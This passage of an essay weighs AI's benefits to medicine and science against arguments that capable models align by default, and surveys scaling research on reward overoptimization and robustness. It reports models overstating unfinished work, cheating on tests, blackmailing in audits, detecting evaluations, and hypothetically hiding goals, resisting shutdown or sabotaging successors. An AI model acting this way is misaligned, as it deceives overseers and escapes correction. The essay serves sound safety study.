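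Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because many drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a very large trial to tell such an effect from chance. Detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about a year would be normal for drugs that work very well. With one year of trials, the drug in the example would take 1.5 years instead of ten, which is 6.7 times faster. The argument is weakest for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. He hopes for reliable early signs in the body that would let researchers finish these trials sooner.

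Amdahl's law also applies to the time one project takes, but a society may care more about how many projects it finishes. If laboratories produced ten times as many good drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would get ten times as many new drugs a year, even though each still took 5.5 years. If hospitals could test no more drugs than before, untested candidates would pile up and the number of new drugs would not rise.

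### Evidence from medicine

The best recent test of whether a lack of intelligence limits medicine is a Microsoft study of diagnosis, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh what each test might reveal against its cost, and debate the possible diagnoses before choosing one.

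박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 22% when they worked from memory and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet. On more ordinary cases from a US emergency department's records, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

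IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from Microsoft's panel method. Microsoft tried models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Improvements in general-purpose models led to better diagnoses, and the optimistic argument depends on this link between capability and benefit.

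The comparison on the hard cases overstates the system's advantage, because the doctors were generalists and a real hospital would send such patients to a specialist or a team of them. The lead of 33 percentage points on emergency cases is more relevant to everyday medicine. But the study was a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, did not establish what would happen to patients. For example, if doctors would have found 25 of those 33 missed diagnoses the next day, and the delay did no harm, then only eight patients in a hundred could benefit, and only if a treatment exists. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

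An earlier failure shows why that study is necessary. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Any test built from past records carries a milder form of this risk, because the records reflect doctors' judgments about what was worth writing down.

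### Evidence from science

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle because it did much better than physics models carefully designed over decades, but he grants that it is a specialized tool in a narrow field. The optimistic argument depends on general systems that speed up research as a whole, and there is less evidence for that. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

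That is his own rough estimate, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the real gain every few months, when it releases new models. But a release does not show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

Speeding up one part of research may only move the bottleneck to another. If AI makes it easier to think of hypotheses, progress depends on how many of them a laboratory can test. A laboratory that used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test them all might now think of 20 and test 12. It would have twice as many ideas but only a fifth more results.

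A backlog of untested hypotheses still has some use, because it gives researchers more to choose from. If one hypothesis in ten is true, and AI could help researchers pick a group in which one in five is true, a laboratory would make twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. Mathematicians don't need patients or laboratory animals to prove a theorem, which may partly explain why AI's most striking scientific results of 2026 were in mathematics.

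### How fast societies can absorb the gains

Even a tool that works well brings no benefit until people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption takes a long time. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers first invent a method, companies then build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better model removes few of those limits.

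For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly affected productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy. Self-driving cars are a more recent example of slow progress. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

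Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of US adults had used generative AI. But this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply a gain of about 25% during the hours in which people used AI. If people used it for half of all working hours with the same gain, productivity would rise by 12.5%, so most of the effect of even the 2024 models was still to come.

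A companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, but not the bottleneck. It also warns that higher productivity can feed an arms race in competitive fields such as law and research. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file ten times as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but their clients are no better off.

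Amodei replied to Patel that AI will take time to spread through the economy, but will spread much faster than any earlier technology. He pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Large companies adopt its coding agent many months later than start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of programmers. But he says they are still adopting it faster than they usually adopt new technology. Anthropic also allows for delay when it buys computing capacity. If it bought capacity on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came a year late, it would go bankrupt, so it buys less.

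Patel doubted that slow diffusion explains why firms still rely on people. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI system could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and the company could copy it as soon as one copy worked well. If firms still prefer people, he suggested, AI systems must lack something that people have, such as the ability to learn a job over months. If he is right, part of what looks like institutional delay is a gap in capability, and adoption would speed up once developers closed that gap. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

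The evidence from 2026 favours Amodei for work done on computers. He told Patel that Anthropic added a few billion dollars of revenue in January. That is hard to reconcile with adoption taking decades, although revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case in medicine, where mistakes kill people and regulators rightly want proof. Narayanan often recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Amodei himself notes that people are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after getting a vaccine.

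### Who receives the gains

The total benefit can be large even if many people end up worse off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but employers need workers less, and the workers' share falls to a quarter. Workers now receive 50 units, 10 fewer than before.

In *Three Observations*, Altman acknowledges that health and prosperity tend to improve with technology on average, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". One of his suggestions is to give everyone on Earth a budget of computing power. He also expects most goods to become much cheaper and land to become more expensive, which would benefit homeowners more than tenants.

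Amodei is fairly optimistic about access to new technology within rich countries, where markets tend to make valuable inventions cheap, as they did with mobile phones, and where voters can demand treatment. He worries more about income. He expects that people will earn more for a time by doing the tasks AI cannot, but that AI will eventually become so good and so cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

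The income gap between countries is already enormous. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the US. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries. Even with no population growth, ten years of that would raise income per person from $2,000 to about $12,400, a sixth of the present American figure. He is more hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the medical benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

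Political power is even harder to share. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace the way he thinks it favours health, because it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield the power of AI.

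## The argument that more capable models are easier to align

The argument from benefits takes it for granted that AI systems will do what people intend. A second optimistic argument gives reasons to expect this, and it starts from the same falling loss:

1. A model that predicts human writing well must represent what people value.
2. Later training doesn't have to teach values from nothing. It only has to direct the model towards what it already represents.
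3. More capable models understand instructions better, so they follow people's intentions better.
4. An aligned model can help its developers to align the next one.

If all four steps hold, scaling helps to solve a problem that it also makes more serious. This view is called alignment by default. In its strong form, alignment needs no special effort because ordinary commercial training will produce it. Most defenders make the weaker claim that known methods will be enough if skilled people keep working hard on them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the most confident defenders, left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Even he has written that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone working on alignment quit.

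Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, places these opinions on a scale of difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). At the easy end, alignment is like developing the steam engine, and developers can train away faults as they notice them. A harder version is like the Apollo programme, and the hardest is like P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger is sceptical of the hardest version but sees little evidence so far that rules out the Apollo version.

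### What a good predictor has to represent

John Wentworth set out the first two steps in *Alignment By Default* in 2020. He begins by imagining a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including the choices that depend on their values, so in one sense it contains those values completely. But nobody could find the values among the molecules or tell another program to pursue them. A system can therefore predict people perfectly without having a usable concept of what they value.

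A molecular simulation of a forest contains all the trees, but no part of it stands for "tree". Neural networks trained only to predict do develop such a part, across a range of designs and datasets. It is often a single unit or a simple combination of units that responds to trees.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that still matters far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk don't affect what an observer across a field sees, because that information is lost in the air between. A network has limited capacity and can't carry all that detail, so it predicts better if it uses the summary.

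Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, and values to be one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of "tree". Human values seem hard to summarize simply, since evolution assembled them from whatever rules of thumb helped people reproduce, but Wentworth replies that trees are biologically messy too. He estimated a chance of about 70% that networks trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values. His doubt came partly from the possibility that natural abstractions might be the wrong way to think about the subject altogether.

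Events since 2020 have favoured this step. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Prominent systems then included AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself and had no exposure to human values, whereas language models learned from what people wrote. Anthropic now trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution, which can guide a model only if the model already understands words such as "helpful" and "harmless". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) takes the idea further and tries to elicit moral judgements from models without human labels.

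Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied 66 values that developers want models to have, and tried to predict how training a model on one value would change its behaviour on the others. Predictions based on the model's internal activity while it applied a value were significantly better than predictions based on a written description of the value. This suggests that models' internal representations of values are connected to how they behave.

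However, a model that predicts text will also represent many related ideas. Concepts of what people praise, what they would choose and what is good for them all help it predict the next word, and each may have its own simple representation. The first step does not establish which of them later training will select.

### From representing values to pursuing them

Accurately understanding what people hope for and fear is compatible with any motive. A successful fraudster, for example, needs to understand this about the victim. Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting the fraudster's letters and the victim's.

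In ordinary use, a model can present work as complete even when it is able to recognize that it isn't. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes large tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 left unfinished but reported as done. When Greenblatt then asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. He leaves open whether the information was readily available to the model while it was working.

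Wentworth's second step is meant to close this gap. Any data developers collect about what people want is only a proxy for what people really want. Suppose the people rating a model's answers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 5% of comparisons, and otherwise prefer the better answer. A model that gives the better answer will agree with them 95% of the time, and a model that gives whatever the raters like will agree 100%. In 40 comparisons the two models will differ about twice, which could easily be noise. If the model already has a simple representation of human values, training may settle on that, because it is the easiest way to score well.

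In 100,000 comparisons, the two models differ about 5,000 times, always in the same direction, and training will favour the one that pleases the raters. The data must therefore be good enough to point to human values, but too poor for the model to learn how the developers collected it. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that does both. More training and a more capable learner could also narrow the range of suitable quality, so scale may help with the first step and hurt with the second.

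He put the chance of success here at 10% to 20%, assuming the first step had succeeded. Multiplying by 70% gives 7% to 14%, and his overall figure was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expected was a kind of deception that needs no intent. Developers keep the systems that seem to work and discard the rest, which selects for systems that appear to do what people want.

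Garriga-Alonso made a much more confident case in November 2025, when he could observe models that Wentworth had only imagined. He argued that alignment with developers' intentions was basically happening. Developers had applied more and more RL, which according to the older theory should have made models pursue reward ruthlessly, but the models had become better at doing what their developers meant. Their written reasoning was mostly honest, and he knew of no case of it containing a plan to take over the world, even though their training text includes plenty of stories about AI doing so. His explanation was that pretraining gives a model such a large and well-specified concept of good behaviour that modest further training pulls the model towards it.

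In a passage that Transformer quotes, Amodei similarly says that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. If so, the second step is smaller than Wentworth supposed. Training would only have to choose among the human-like characters that the predictor can already play, rather than connect an indifferent predictor to a concept of human values.

Developers may also be able to influence which characters are available. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well aligned the model turns out. Choosing that text to improve alignment lowered average benchmark scores by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* notes that training on a narrow set of behaviours still changes how models behave elsewhere in unexpected ways, so selecting a character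 is less precise than the optimistic account suggests.

### The cases that have not arrived yet

Hubinger concedes a good deal of this. He considers current models pretty well aligned, and says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. His objection is that the tests so far have been easy ones. In early 2024 he had named three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he checked how each had turned out:

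| Source of misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5%, because predictors have remained predictors despite much scaling |
| RL that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| RL on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet, and still his greatest concern |

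Hubinger expects misaligned characters to become harder to detect. A predictor can imitate a villainous computer from fiction or act out its best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so RL favours the fictional characters, whose blackmail is easy to spot. As the model becomes more capable, RL will favour the more capable character, and a misaligned one would hide its intentions better. Garriga-Alonso replies that no superintelligence has written any training text, so a model's guess at one would probably be incoherent. Hubinger answers that the change would be gradual and that developers will apply a great deal of training pressure.

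He worries most about jobs such as running a company. Training an agent to make money over many years rewards it for gathering resources and influence and for avoiding shutdown, whatever else it is trying to do. Enough training on such tasks may create an agent with stable long-term goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that its developers leave its goals alone. Training on outcomes would then reward the good behaviour without correcting the goals, which could be anything.

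Garriga-Alonso rejects the last two stages. He thinks they describe most agents that are mathematically possible, while developers start from a model that reasons much as people do and can learn to accept correction. Developers can also check more than outcomes. For example, they can have other models read the agent's reasoning, or use probes, which are simple programs that detect signs of lying in a network's internal activity. Hubinger responds that if a task can't be done well without seeking power, training will select models that seek it, even if they started out pleasant. Detecting a misaligned model also doesn't fix it, and training the model to satisfy the detector may only teach it to evade detection.

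The two disagree about how far long training can move a model from its human-like starting point. Hubinger proposes to study this empirical question before it becomes urgent, using models that researchers deliberately make misaligned.

He also worries about work that people can't check. Developers can now read a transcript, see that something is wrong and change the training. Once a model's actions are too complex for them to follow, they will no longer have a right answer to train towards. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can still verify a proof, but no comparable program can certify that a business plan is honest or that a safety experiment was fair.

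### Capability and good behaviour across releases

The third step, that better models follow intentions better, looked doubtful in early 2025. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the first models with heavy RL cheated on software tests and showed high rates of deception. He was so nervous that he wrote an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Within six months, Anthropic's models were far better aligned, and OpenAI's and Google's had improved too.

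Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best overall measure available. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI sees the same trend but adds that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

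Capability and alignment may have risen together without one causing the other, just as a chart of time horizons can't isolate the effect of compute. Leike credits deliberate work. His team made example data, practice tasks for RL and data for the reward model to stop models from blackmailing people and acting in similar ways, and the behaviour fell to almost zero. He also notes that it would be pretty easy to make an equally smart but evil version of Claude. On this evidence, capable models respond well to steering, but developers still have to decide how the models should behave and train them to do so.

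Alignment has not improved with every release. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of aligned behaviour. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had scored better than Mythos 5 on various measures in the audit.

Greenblatt doubts that the audits measure what matters. He finds that models oversell their work and sometimes cheat, mostly on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. In his experience, their ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well. This is close to the failure that Wentworth predicted, and Greenblatt likewise sees no sign of deliberate sabotage. He blames RL that rewards apparent success. He admits that he uses the models in unusually demanding ways. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought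 it very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

Good audit results are also harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. Leike considers the effect minor because removing a dataset that caused much of this awareness in an earlier model left that model both less aware of tests and better behaved. But that finding may not carry over to the newer models, and cheema notes that Anthropic has published little on how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

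Even a real improvement in alignment can leave people less safe. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the company's analogy with mountain guides. An experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by taking them on harder climbs. If a new model fails half as often, but people trust it with work where each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times as great. Anthropic reported that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and that its skill with software made it better at working around restrictions. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low"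 to "low", after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Safety methods that improve with compute

A proposal called the Sweet Lesson applies Sutton's bitter lesson to safety. If methods that use growing computation work best in the long run, researchers should prefer safety methods that also improve with more computation. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and a longer debate should make the judge's verdict more trustworthy. A model can also use extra tokens to reason about its developer's written rules before it answers. Barak similarly says that the field needs ways to turn computation into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to intentions.

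This would make the optimistic argument depend less on luck, because developers could use compute to improve alignment as well as capability, rather than hope that alignment comes with capability. It works only if the result a method approaches as compute grows without limit is safe. Training against a reward model illustrates the danger, because too much of it leads to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Larger reward models reduce this divergence, but developers must enlarge them quickly enough to keep up with the model being scored.

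### Letting each model help to align the next

Leike thinks people can leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to a model, if they can build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Such a model would be roughly as capable as a human researcher, so its developers could still understand its work. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was at OpenAI, Leike said he was also hopeful because judging research is often easier than producing it.

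By January 2026, Anthropic had automated part of its alignment research. Claude wrote almost all the research code, ran the audits and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. But Leike reported that much of a year's work had brought little progress on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, and alignment research is such a task. He hopes to get around this by separating out the parts that researchers can measure, or by letting models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

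Garriga-Alonso compares the process to mathematical induction. An aligned model can help supervise its successor, which will be the less capable of the two for most of its training. Developers can therefore instil good values in the successor early and maintain them as it improves. He cites an experiment in which people with limited knowledge, helped by AI, successfully supervised a more knowledgeable model.

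Induction requires every step to hold. If each model had a 95% chance of passing on its alignment intact, alignment would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99% per step, the chance would be about 90%. These figures assume that nobody repairs errors, which is too pessimistic if errors are visible. Wentworth feared hidden errors, because a system that tries to look helpful will design a successor that is even better at looking helpful. He thought alignment by default had one advantage here, since a model that really was pursuing human values would have no such error to pass on, but nobody could be sure that it was pursuing them.

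Hubinger supports using models for alignment research but thinks that people must keep working on the hard problems too. He fears that a misaligned model, if asked to help train its successor, could sabotage the work by aligning the successor to its own goals. The first model would not need to be able to seize power itself, because it could leave that to the successor. He also expects the difference in capability between one model and the next to grow, because progress is exponential. Whether it grows depends on the unit of measurement. If time horizons double with each generation, the gap grows in hours but stays the same on a logarithmic scale, and nobody knows which scale better reflects the difficulty of supervision.

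In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a reader raises a problem that can arise even without sabotage. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it in one case out of five. Redwood Research describes something like this already happening, with reviewing models sometimes accepting misleading accounts of another model's work, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

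Barak is encouraged that models have done little scheming or colluding so far, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. He also sees alignment continuing to improve beyond the level at which human supervision alone would have been enough. But he opposes leaving the rest of the work to AI, because he doesn't believe one clever idea would complete alignment, and companies will keep giving models more consequential work while the research continues.

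The risk in this plan depends on whether developers will get second chances. Garriga-Alonso expects many, arguing that engineers learn from a bridge that falls, and that new models are too expensive and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This argument requires that failures be noticeable and that each model resemble the one before. Anthropic relies on such a resemblance when it cites experience with earlier models as evidence that newer ones have no severe hidden misalignment. But its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of this assessment.

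## How safety-related behaviour changes as models grow

Some measures of safety-related behaviour improve as models grow, and others worsen. Larger reward models are harder to exploit, and very large models avoid some mistakes that medium-sized ones make. But models that predict text better are harder to monitor. Cheating on tests and resistance to attack seem to depend at least as much on how developers train a model as on its size.

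Only some of this evidence isolates the effect of scale. To do that, researchers have to compare models of different sizes from one family that share a training recipe. Most recent figures compare commercial releases, so, like charts of progress over time, they can't separate the effect of scale from that of other changes.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that offered prize money for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The contest organisers collected 11 datasets that showed this pattern, using models of up to 280 billion parameters. The paper suggests that flaws in the training objective and data could cause it.

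One of the tasks, hindsight neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. The average result is a loss of $85, so the right answer is no, even if the player happened to win. The prompt begins with correctly solved examples in which the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so the answers fit both a rule about the odds and a rule about the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models generally started near chance on this task and fell below it at about 10²² training operations. Pure guessing would have kept them near chance, so the larger models, which were better at learning from the prompt, were probably applying the outcome rule consistently. Wentworth worries about the same problem in training data, which can fit both what people want and something simpler.

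More scale often fixed the problem. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. PaLM's average score over ten tasks fell with model size and then rose again. Their explanation is that a medium-sized model can learn the distracting rule, but only a larger one can avoid it. GPT-4's later success at hindsight neglect fits this account.

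Good trends can reverse too. McKenzie and colleagues report that the contest's tasks helped reveal inverted-U trends, in which scores rise with model size and then fall. A developer who sees a safety measure improve across three sizes of model therefore can't be sure that it will improve again in a larger one.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is an older example. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) notes that larger models were more likely to repeat these misconceptions. A better predictor of web text might well do this, because people on the web repeat them too. The paper warns that users may trust a model more because its writing sounds natural and it does well on established tests, and so miss where it has become worse.

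Newer models also show some inverse scaling, though on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion on 1,485 benchmark problems. The small models did systematically better on 115 of them (7.7%), where their accuracy averaged 66.1%, against 41.5% for the large models. The size of that gap is not very informative, because the researchers selected the problems on which small models did better. According to the study, requiring short answers can reverse the ranking, which suggests that the large models lost points by writing too much rather than from a lack of knowledge.

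### Optimizing against a learned reward

The evidence that size can help is clearer for reward models, which stand in for human raters during RL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the real quality of a language model's answers changes as developers push harder for a high score from the reward model.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to score the results.

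The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. This usually selects a good answer when n is small, but as n grows into the thousands, the program increasingly selects answers that the small reward model overrates. The small model's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls.

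Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it.

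For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The following table uses invented values, with α = 1, to show what happens when β halves:

| Distance d | Answers to choose from | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 2.00 |

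At a distance of 4, the gain from the less reliable reward model has fallen to zero, while the gain from the more reliable one has just peaked. Larger reward models have a smaller β, so their peak is higher and comes later. In the RL experiments, α was nearly the same at every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came almost entirely from its smaller β.

Treating a reward model's score as an answer's true quality plus a random error explains part of this. If both follow a bell curve and the variance of the quality is four times that of the error, then 80% of any gain in the score is improved quality and 20% is error. A larger reward model makes smaller errors, so more of the gain is improved quality. But quality would then rise more slowly than the score and never fall, so the fall must have another cause, such as errors that become much larger on unusual answers.

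Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the size of the language model while keeping the reward model fixed. The model with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its apparent and real quality was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to exploit a flawed reward faster. However, the paper tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and developers now apply much more RL, which increases the pressure that eventually makes quality fall.

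Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so even a large reward model needs enough preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers still lack a formula for how much optimization a given dataset can support.

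Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences between answers, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so size helped here too.

Using a gold model makes the experiment affordable, but the results are probably too optimistic. The gold model and its imitators share a basic design, so they may make the same mistakes, and an answer that both wrongly rate highly counts as good. Real people might notice the decline earlier.

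### Resistance to attack

A robust model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In image recognition, larger models are more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to results from many models and found that attack success rates fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The rate was close to 50% for some small models and below 15% for the largest. The models differed in design and training, though those of similar size gave similar results. Several of the tests used random noise or ordinary image corruption, which is easier to withstand than an opponent who adapts to the model.

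*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), from the research organization FAR AI, compared models of different sizes within two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust to attacks. When the researchers trained models to withstand attacks, the larger ones learned from fewer examples but used more compute.

The attackers could also add compute. When both sides doubled their compute, the attackers' success rate rose, but their advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continued far enough, defenders would eventually have the advantage, although an attacker needs to succeed only once. The study does not establish that the trend will continue.

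### Consistent and inconsistent failures

How a model fails may matter as much as how often. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has learned the wrong target, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time is unreliable. A developer might find the consistent error more easily, but a highly capable agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be far more dangerous than an unreliable one.

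Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, put numbers on this distinction. They ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance has an incoherence of 1.

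Models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions, meaning that a larger share of their error came from random variation. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were clearly less coherent, though about equally accurate.

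The Qwen3 models share a common design and range up to 32 billion parameters, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of scale. On general-knowledge questions, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy.

Because incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example:

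| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

In this invented example, the larger model is twice as incoherent as the smaller one, but it has half the variance and a sixth of the squared bias.

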